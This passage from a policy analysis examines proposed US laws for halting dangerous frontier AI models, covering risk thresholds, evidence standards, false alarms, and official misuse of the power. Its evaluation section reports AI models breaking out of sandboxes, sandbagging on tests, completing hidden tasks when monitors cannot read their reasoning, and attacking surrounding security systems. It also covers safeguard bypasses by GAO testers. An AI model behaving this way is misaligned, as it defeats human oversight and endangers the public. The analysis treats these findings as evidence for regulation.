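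As introduced, the FRONTIER Act might not stop a state from passing a ban like the one New York removed. The state could argue that a simple prohibition on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, enforced by its attorney general, falls outside transparency, audits and incident reports, the three areas in which the Act would limit state law. It probably could not require developers to get an outside body's approval before release, because the audit clause mentions such approvals. The Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model, but that rule would not apply to states. Developers would reply that a state ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and the courts would have to decide.

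In June, Anthropic wanted Congress to preempt state law only if federal rules were at least as strong as the company's own proposals, and even then only narrowly. Its October draft would override some state laws but set a higher bar for blocking a model than the June framework did, so it falls short of the company's June standard.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. States could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, but it would override weaker ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These changes do not concern emergency orders. Trahan had not released the bill's text by 29 November,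 so it was still unclear whether the revised bill keeps the July version's blocking power unchanged.

A federal floor would answer Carson's objection but give the industry much less of what it wants, since a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Someone would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". That is easy if a state requires incident reports within 3 days and federal law allows 15, but harder if the state requires fewer audits and publishes all of them. ARI's more cautious version would let compliance with a federal rule satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective, and it would leave other state laws as they are.

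Senators have not settled the matter either. A draft that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released in March 2026 would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Senate negotiators have also discussed combining a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for developers.

### After the November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the Congress that convenes in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Every bill described here will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

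Congress has little time left to pass these bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. By late November Trahan was instead rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she may go ahead without him. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. The Sanders bill went to the Senate commerce committee and the Casar bill to the House oversight committee.

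Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsors the Kill Switch bill, wants it passed before January, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reports. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, making him their fourth-ranking member. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and says he would reject federal standards that stop states from setting stricter ones. His Republican partner on the Kill Switch bill, Nathaniel Moran, is one of three chairs of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked the new Congress to create authority to halt catastrophically risky models.

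To pass a law, Democrats will need at least four Republican senators, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each house, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every Democrat voted to override. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". He also has reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, which would limit his administration's freedom to act as it did in June. But the bill would give his commerce secretary a far clearer legal power than export law does, so a bargain is possible.

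Such a bargain would probably involve state law. Companies may accept a blocking power they expect the government to use rarely if they get relief from state rules they have to follow every day. Trahan's revision reduces that relief, which makes her bill more attractive to Democrats but less attractive to the Republicans whose votes it needs. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

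## When a risk is unacceptable, and how certain the authority must be

A law against "unacceptable" risks has to settle how large and how likely a harm must be, what officials should compare the model with, and how strong their evidence must be. Two officials who agree on everything except the standard of evidence can still reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### Size, probability, comparison and evidence

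The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft both set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher one, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could therefore be dangerous enough for a judge to suspend but still fall below the level of harm its developer plans for.

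The draft bill's dollar figure isn't especially high for cyberattacks, although The News International describes the bill's figures as high standards. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. But much of that was lost business, and the FRONTIER Act counts only property damage.

An estimate of the probability of harm must state the period it covers, because a 5 percent chance of catastrophe per year is only about a 0.6 percent chance during the 45 days that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last. The probability also has to be weighed against the size of the harm. A model with a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, while one with a 60 percent chance of killing 60 people has an expected toll of 36. If a law required the harm to be more likely than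 not, officials could block only the second model.

An authority can judge a model by the absolute risk or by the risk the model adds. Suppose attackers using existing models already have a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new model would raise it to 6 percent. The absolute risk is 6 percent and the added risk is 1 percentage point. The FRONTIER Act is closer to an added-risk test, because it excludes help that people could get from public sources. The outcome of a case could therefore depend on whether a rival's chatbot counts as a "public source".

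OpenAI uses two baselines to judge risk. To decide whether a model is dangerous in biology, it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a new model doesn't look harmless just because chatbots released since then offer similar help. But another clause lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

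If the legal baseline moved with the market, one reckless release could lower the standard for everyone. Two companies with equally dangerous models could also each argue that blocking only their own model is pointless, since customers could use the other. These are further reasons to fix the baseline and to treat equally dangerous models together.

American law has several standards for how strong evidence must be. ARI would require "substantial evidence" to extend an emergency order, which means enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not. In most civil lawsuits, the plaintiff must show that their claim is more likely true than not. A state must meet a stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence", to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will.

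The authority may only have to prove that a model creates a small chance of harm, and the standard of proof then applies to that claim. For example, officials could be 95 percent sure that a model adds a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per year. A developer who replies that a catastrophe is unlikely has not disputed their evidence.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra had reached that level. An authority that could act whenever a developer failed to rule out a danger could have stepped in during August, while one that had to prove the danger would have waited for more tests.

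### Five kinds of trigger

**A compute threshold** is the easiest trigger to apply, because officials can read the figure from a training plan. But compute is a crude measure of danger, so most proposals use it only to decide which models to examine. The Sanders and Casar bills come closest to using it as the trigger itself, since the pause they propose would cover every system of at least 10^25 operations.

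**A measured capability** is something testers find that a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model can do one of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help;
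- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

Under a capability trigger, officials don't have to trust a developer's filters, but they would have to block a capable model even if its developer had made it very hard to misuse.

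**Risk remaining after safeguards** is closer to what the public cares about. Under Anthropic's June framework, developers would have to publish an assessment of the remaining risk in each category at least every six months. The public version should let outsiders follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion. This trigger gives a company a reason to improve its safeguards, but it requires much more judgment because officials have to estimate how often safeguards will fail against people trying to defeat them.

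**An incident** provides real-world evidence, and the AI Kill Switch Act would make one the condition for a shutdown. Anthropic's framework is weaker here because an incident is not one of the four violations that would let the agency seek a remedy. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that injures someone.

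**A procedural failure**, such as a missing evaluation, is the simplest trigger to prove in court. It would block a harmless model if its report was late and allow a dangerous one if its reports were complete. But without this trigger, a company that expected a bad result could avoid the others by skipping the test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, argues that the risks will remain unless rules change companies' incentives in what they test and how they fix problems.

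A law could let the authority hold a deployment until the developer submits a missing evaluation, but require a finding about the remaining risk before imposing a longer block.

### What "foreseeable", "significant" and "imminent" demand

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated harm of that general kind. The harm does not have to be likely or predictable in detail. In 2025 OpenAI warned of models that could bypass sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them, so the breakout of July 2026 was foreseeable in this sense. A foreseeability requirement will seldom protect developers, because they can hardly call a danger unforeseeable when they test for it themselves.

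"Significant" is harder to apply, because Anthropic's framework requires a "significant risk" without giving a number. In the model reports on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the chemical and biological risk from Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards, as "low but not negligible". The company presumably doesn't consider a low risk significant. But if "not negligible" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, which most people would call significant. Legislators could at least require evaluators to give a range of probabilities, however rough, so that officials and judges would know how much risk they were accepting.

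A danger is imminent when it is about to arise. Anthropic's June framework uses imminence only to speed up the procedure, but the October draft makes it a condition for any block, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the evaluator must warn the Commerce Department when a listed event might be about to happen.

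It is very hard to show that harm is imminent before a model is released. The public doesn't have the model yet, and any criminals who will misuse it may not have planned anything. Testers can find out what the model can do, but not who will use it or when. In the earlier example, an evaluator reported weak filters on 20 March and criminals attacked the power grid on 10 May. On a strict reading of "imminent", the agency would have needed to know about the criminals to block the model.

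American law gives some support to a looser reading. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about land contaminated by waste, the Supreme Court said that the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "present or impending" fits this reading. But waste can poison people without anyone intending it, so a developer could argue that a model on a server, unlike waste, is no threat until somebody misuses it.

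A strict reading would also favour action against faster dangers over more serious ones. A cyberattack can follow within days of a release, but a biological weapon would probably take months to make. Officials could more easily call the cyberattack imminent, even if the biological weapon would kill far more people.

### How many false alarms to accept

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. The test would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, and miss 2 dangerous models. Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, about 27 percent, would be dangerous, even though the test classifies about 95 percent of all models correctly.

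Blocking all 67 may still be worthwhile. Let H be the average harm averted by blocking a dangerous model and C the loss from blocking a safe one. Ignoring other losses, blocking them all is worthwhile if 18H is greater than 49C, which means H must be more than about 2.7 times C. If blocking a dangerous model also causes a loss of C, because the public misses out on its benefits too, H must be more than about 3.7 times C.

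The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are.

| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Blocking pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 0.2 × C |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2.7 × C |
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 28 × C |

H is an average that includes the cases where a dangerous model never causes a disaster. The company in the earlier example expects $3 million a day from its model. If that revenue is a rough measure of what a block costs society, blocking a safe model for 90 days costs $270 million. In the middle row, blocking is worthwhile if H is more than about $735 million. A dangerous model with a 10 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage has an H of only $100 million, which is below that threshold. If the possible damage is $100 billion, H is $10 billion,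 and blocking is worthwhile even in the bottom row.

Short holds need less justification. A one-week hold on a safe model would cost $21 million on the same assumptions, so officials could impose one on fairly weak evidence, as long as they used the week for further tests and lifted the hold if the model passed. This is the best argument for two-stage orders like those in the FRONTIER Act.

A real authority would not know any of these rates. If it reviewed 30 frontier models a year and 2 percent were dangerous, it would encounter a dangerous one about every 20 months. It would also have trouble learning from its decisions, because it could never observe whether a model it blocked would have caused a disaster.

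The calculation is unreliable for very large harms whose probability nobody can estimate well. Suppose someone claims that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which would justify blocking the model on almost any view of its benefits. If the true chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is 8. No test could distinguish these two probabilities, so the decision would depend on a guess. Officials who applied this method consistently might block every model for which somebody could describe a route to extinction.

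Ignoring such risks isn't safe either, because a calculation showing a tiny risk may itself be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error, most of the danger probably comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

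For harms like these, legislators might do better to set a condition than to ask officials for an expected value. The condition could be that there is a specific, plausible route from the model's abilities to the catastrophe. If it is met, the developer would have to show that its safeguards block that route. OpenAI uses a similar test to decide which dangers to track. It requires a plausible causal path to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant capability, which excludes purely speculative claims. However, a real danger could fail this test because nobody has yet learned to measure it.

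### How good the evidence was in 2026

Evaluators have struggled to keep tests of hacking ability up to date with the models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. This is good evidence that Astra's ability was real, though 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample.

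Once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test can't measure how much stronger the next model is. Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of many of Anthropic's tests, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the model's safety report. The company's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low therefore involved judgment calls.

Biological evidence is slower to collect. In an outside review of Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, MCNAIR notes that the finding depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. Experts can notice a plausible but useless answer that an automatic scorer would accept. But they take time, they may disagree, and another team can't easily repeat their work during a 30-day review. Anthropic used only automated tests of biological ability for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 because that model was not at the frontier.

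A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better tools or instructions. An approval would therefore need an expiry date, or a rule for reopening it when someone discovers a better technique.

Test results also depend on which safeguards are on. Developers usually switch them off to measure what a model can do, so a regulator who treated those results as a measure of the risk to the public would overestimate that risk. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on the new V8 test using a version with special access for security work, not the one ordinary customers use. A regulator who assumed that safeguards will hold would underestimate the risk. When testers tried to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If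 each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time. This isn't an estimate of how often attackers would succeed, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses other filters and monitors accounts.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. Its investigators posed as attackers in scenarios involving an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

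This is strong evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards of the time, but much weaker evidence of added risk, because the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, and GAO pointed to its methodology in response. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms.

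A model that can tell it is being tested may also do badly on purpose, which leads testers to underestimate its abilities, or behave unusually well, which leads them to overestimate its reliability. OpenAI proposes dealing with deliberate underperformance by finding test methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. Monitoring helps with some kinds of concealment. In Anthropic's tests, automated monitors almost always caught Claude Opus 5.5 carrying out a hidden task when they could read its reasoning, but on one test in which they could not, the model succeeded 49 percent of the time. Confidence in such a model therefore depends partly on whether its written reasoning stays readable and honest.

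A developer's risk rating can change without any change to the model. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 5 would act in unintended and catastrophic ways as very low. In August the company raised its general estimate of this risk to low, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Raising the estimate was reasonable, but an authority that had relied on the July rating would have been overconfident.

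Officials therefore need a rule for what to do when evaluators disagree. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if either the developer or the outside evaluator found significant risk. With more evaluators, such a rule would produce more false alarms. Suppose three evaluators each had the error rates in the earlier example and made their mistakes independently. About 14 percent of safe models would be flagged by at least one of them. If two had to agree, that share would fall below 1 percent, and they would still catch about 97 percent of dangerous models.

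Evaluators who use the same tests will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A government body that published separate results would help, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the American body, CAISI (which now has a new name), had stopped publishing its research.

### Three models under the competing triggers

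All three models below almost certainly took more than 10^25 operations to train, so a compute threshold would have brought each under review but would not have helped officials distinguish between them. The table shows what an authority might have decided from the public evidence under the other triggers.

| Trigger | Claude Fable 5, after the Amazon report | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
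| Capability | Depends on the level chosen, and the report changes little | Block at "Critical" | Block at CB-1, allow at CB-2 |
| Risk after safeguards | Short hold to test how far the bypass goes | Allow, if the safeguards work as OpenAI says | Probably allow |
| Added risk | Allow, if Anthropic's comparison is right | Allow only if the safeguards work | Allow, because similar models were already available |
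| Incident that caused harm | None confirmed | None known | None known |
| Procedural failure | None known | None known | None known |
| Imminent catastrophe | Weak evidence | Doubtful while the safeguards hold | Little evidence |

The important fact about Fable 5 was that Amazon's researchers had got past its safeguards. A trigger based only on capability would not have covered this, because the underlying model was just as capable before the report as after it. Under a test of remaining risk, officials would have asked whether the technique gave users only minor help or access to all of the model's hacking abilities. They could reasonably have imposed a hold of a few days to find out.

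Under a test of added risk, officials would have struggled to defend a longer block unless they could refute Anthropic's claim that weaker models did the same things. The government cited only national security, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. A law that required officials to compare equally capable models would have made them explain that choice.

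The triggers give the most conflicting results for Astra. OpenAI itself reported that Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and taken full control of a well-defended operating system, so its capability was not in serious dispute. Under its 2025 rules, the company was to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its protections, and concluded that they sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

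If Astra's safeguards work, the public gets a useful model with little added danger. But the safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These false alarms burden users much less than blocking the whole model would.

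If the safeguards fail, attackers get abilities that OpenAI had not found in any of its earlier models. Most of the public evidence that the safeguards work came from OpenAI. One of its tests assigned models a hacking task and tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but the test was a simulation, and OpenAI later held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay reliably within what users had authorised. For a model this capable, it would be reasonable to require the developer to prove to an outside evaluator, before release, that the safeguards work.

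Whether an authority would have blocked Opus 5.5 depends on the capability level that officials chose as the trigger. Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 as a precaution, but says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model has reached that level. A trigger at CB-1 would therefore have blocked Opus 5.5 because it might have reached the level. The same trigger would have blocked Opus 5 in July, so Opus 5.5 added little risk of this kind. But the FRONTIER Act's catastrophe threshold doesn't require a new weapon, since a known one could easily injure more than 50 people. An authority applying that law could not dismiss CB-1 and would have to examine how well the safeguards worked.

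Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 because expert testers found the same weaknesses as in Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that non-specialists did not notice. These weaknesses are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading weapons scientist, but weaker reasons to think it couldn't help one, because an expert would catch many of the errors.

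This distinction matters because Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier description concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. In June the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that it was much less clear than for earlier models that this one was below CB-2. Opus 5.5 is probably at least as capable in this area, so it might well have crossed the threshold as first described. The legislature or the authority should write any capability level that has legal force, and a developer should not be able to change it.

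## How the power could be misused and what would restrain it

An official with the power to block dangerous models can misuse it by blocking a harmless model to punish its developer or by approving a dangerous one to please its developer. American constitutional law already guards against some of these abuses. Congress could add more protections, but many would slow the response to a real emergency.

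### Punishing a company the government dislikes

Officials who want to hurt a company can usually find a technical reason to act against its products, and outsiders can rarely check a claim about national security. The best recent evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. The dispute was over government purchasing, so it didn't block public access to any model, but it shows how officials may use power over a company's products and how much courts will allow.

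The facts come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

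On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have implied that the company was essential to national security. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A four-page memo supporting it warned that Anthropic might alter or disable its models during a war and criticized its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

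The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin applied the usual test for retaliation against speech. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same even without the speech.

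On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had failed to prove this. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any supply-chain concern before the dispute became public, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's statement. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo, told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond and had exceeded the statute, which doesn't authorise a boycott by every contractor.

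On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the opposite way under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges reasoned that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, it might train in others that stopped the model from doing military work the Pentagon considered authorised. The statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It attributed the designation to the failed contract talks rather than Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront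 enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not buying Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Lin's ruling, however, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and that uncertainty doesn't explain why a contractor that makes boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

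Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and called the designation a pretext (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, but the court seems not to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, while other agencies may use the model.

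The wording of the statutes mattered a great deal. Lin was applying a law about sabotage by an adversary, which was hard to stretch to cover an open disagreement over contract terms. The word "manipulate" was much easier to stretch, and a blocking law whose only standard was "unacceptable risk" would be easier still.

The litigation was also slow. Lin gave her final ruling six months after the president's announcement, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days even on an expedited schedule. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, describing the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer's model could therefore lose most of its value before the developer won such a case.

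Officials can also use threats to block a model without issuing an order, as the government may have done when it asked for limits on GPT-5.6. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. An AI developer could sue on the same theory, but it would need proof of the threat. Strict rules for formal orders could make the problem worse by giving officials a reason to apply pressure informally instead. A law could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a model and send the record to Congress.

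### Controlling what models say

If officials can delay a model's release, its developer has reason to change whatever the officials dislike about it, including its political answers. China's regulator demands such changes openly. An American official could press for them indirectly, by raising new questions about the safety tests and delaying the release until the developer made the model more flattering.

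American officials have already shown an interest in what chatbots say. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The same month Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from four AI companies after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents for his record on antisemitism. Neither action blocked a model, and a government may set conditions for what it buys. But a company that could ignore a letter from Missouri might give in to officials who could impose a delay costing it $3 million a day.

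Londoño (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. The usual reply is to limit the power to catastrophic risks. This would help a lot, because an official would struggle to present a rude answer about the president as a catastrophic risk. It would not help if a developer quietly gave in to government pressure, so Congress should also forbid the authority from asking for any change to the political or social views in a model's answers.

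### Capture by large developers

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company with billions at stake will hire lobbyists and lawyers, while each member of the public has too little at stake to follow the details. The fixed costs of complying with regulation also favour the largest companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and 10 percent for one earning $200 million.

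*Freedom First*, from the libertarian group The Advocates, predicts that such rules will keep out small competitors, though it offers no evidence about AI. The law professor Nita Farahany relays a more specific worry, that restrictions on open-weight models would benefit companies that sell access to closed ones. Open weights could be dangerous even if those companies have a commercial motive to exaggerate the danger, so officials can't dismiss it just because a competitor has pointed it out.

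Anthropic has drafted rules for itself and its competitors, which makes it the obvious example of a company that might use regulation to exclude small rivals. But a wish for lighter regulation explains its October bill at least as well. Most of the proposals also exempt small developers, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it.

Rules that initially cover only large developers could later protect them from smaller competitors. If training becomes much cheaper and Congress leaves a computing threshold unchanged, university laboratories and start-ups will cross it. To limit the burden on them, Congress could set fees in proportion to revenue and have government staff test small developers' models for free. These measures would cost public money but would not let dangerous models through.

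### Officials who fear blame

If an official approves a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know who approved it, but if the official delays a useful model, the people who would have benefited may never find out. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm, and blocking a safe one costs the public $100 million. Blocking a model is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1 percent. An official who feels only a tenth of the cost of delay will block a model when that chance is above about 0.1 percent.

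Henry Miller, who led the Food and Drug Administration's review of genetically engineered insulin, later described an example. In 1982, when reviews usually took more than two years, his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. He said his supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong, and that he got the approval signed while the supervisor was on holiday. Miller became a critic of the agency, but the motive he describes is easy to believe.

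Fear of blame can make officials too lenient as well as too strict. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, grounding the fleet would have caused immediate, visible disruption, and the US aviation authority didn't do so until after a second crash. An AI agency might likewise be far too cautious about releasing a model, then hesitate to withdraw it once it was popular and hospitals and banks were using it. Publishing the estimated harm from each delay alongside the estimated risk would give officials some reason to take both seriously.

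### Evaluators whom developers pay

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much it matters who pays an evaluator. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

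For a randomly chosen half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

This strongly supports the central fund that ARI proposes for AI. The method may work less well for AI models, because anyone can repeat a smoke measurement, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Random assignment also needs qualified evaluators, and very few exist yet.

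### An agency too weak or too friendly to act

An agency can also fail because its staff are friendly with the companies it supervises or because it depends on them. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the Minerals Management Service both policed offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it. In May 2010, an inspector general reported that some of the agency's staff in Louisiana had accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from oil companies. The government then broke up the agency.

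The government is also a customer for AI models. In April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had started using it. One bill would have the NSA review models before release, and its reviewers might then have to reject a model that their colleagues wanted.

American courts can do little when an agency fails to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A developer can sue if the agency wrongly blocks its model, but a citizen usually can't sue if the agency fails to block a dangerous one, so an agency that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to do nothing. Congress could partly correct this by requiring the agency to answer any serious warning from an evaluator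 in writing within a few days and to send the answer to an inspector general.

### Whether model weights and outputs are protected expression

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. How strictly courts apply it depends on how a rule affects speech. If a rule doesn't affect speech, the government only needs a rational reason for it. If a rule burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the rule to serve an important purpose and not burden much more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at a message faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling purpose and no less restrictive way to achieve it.

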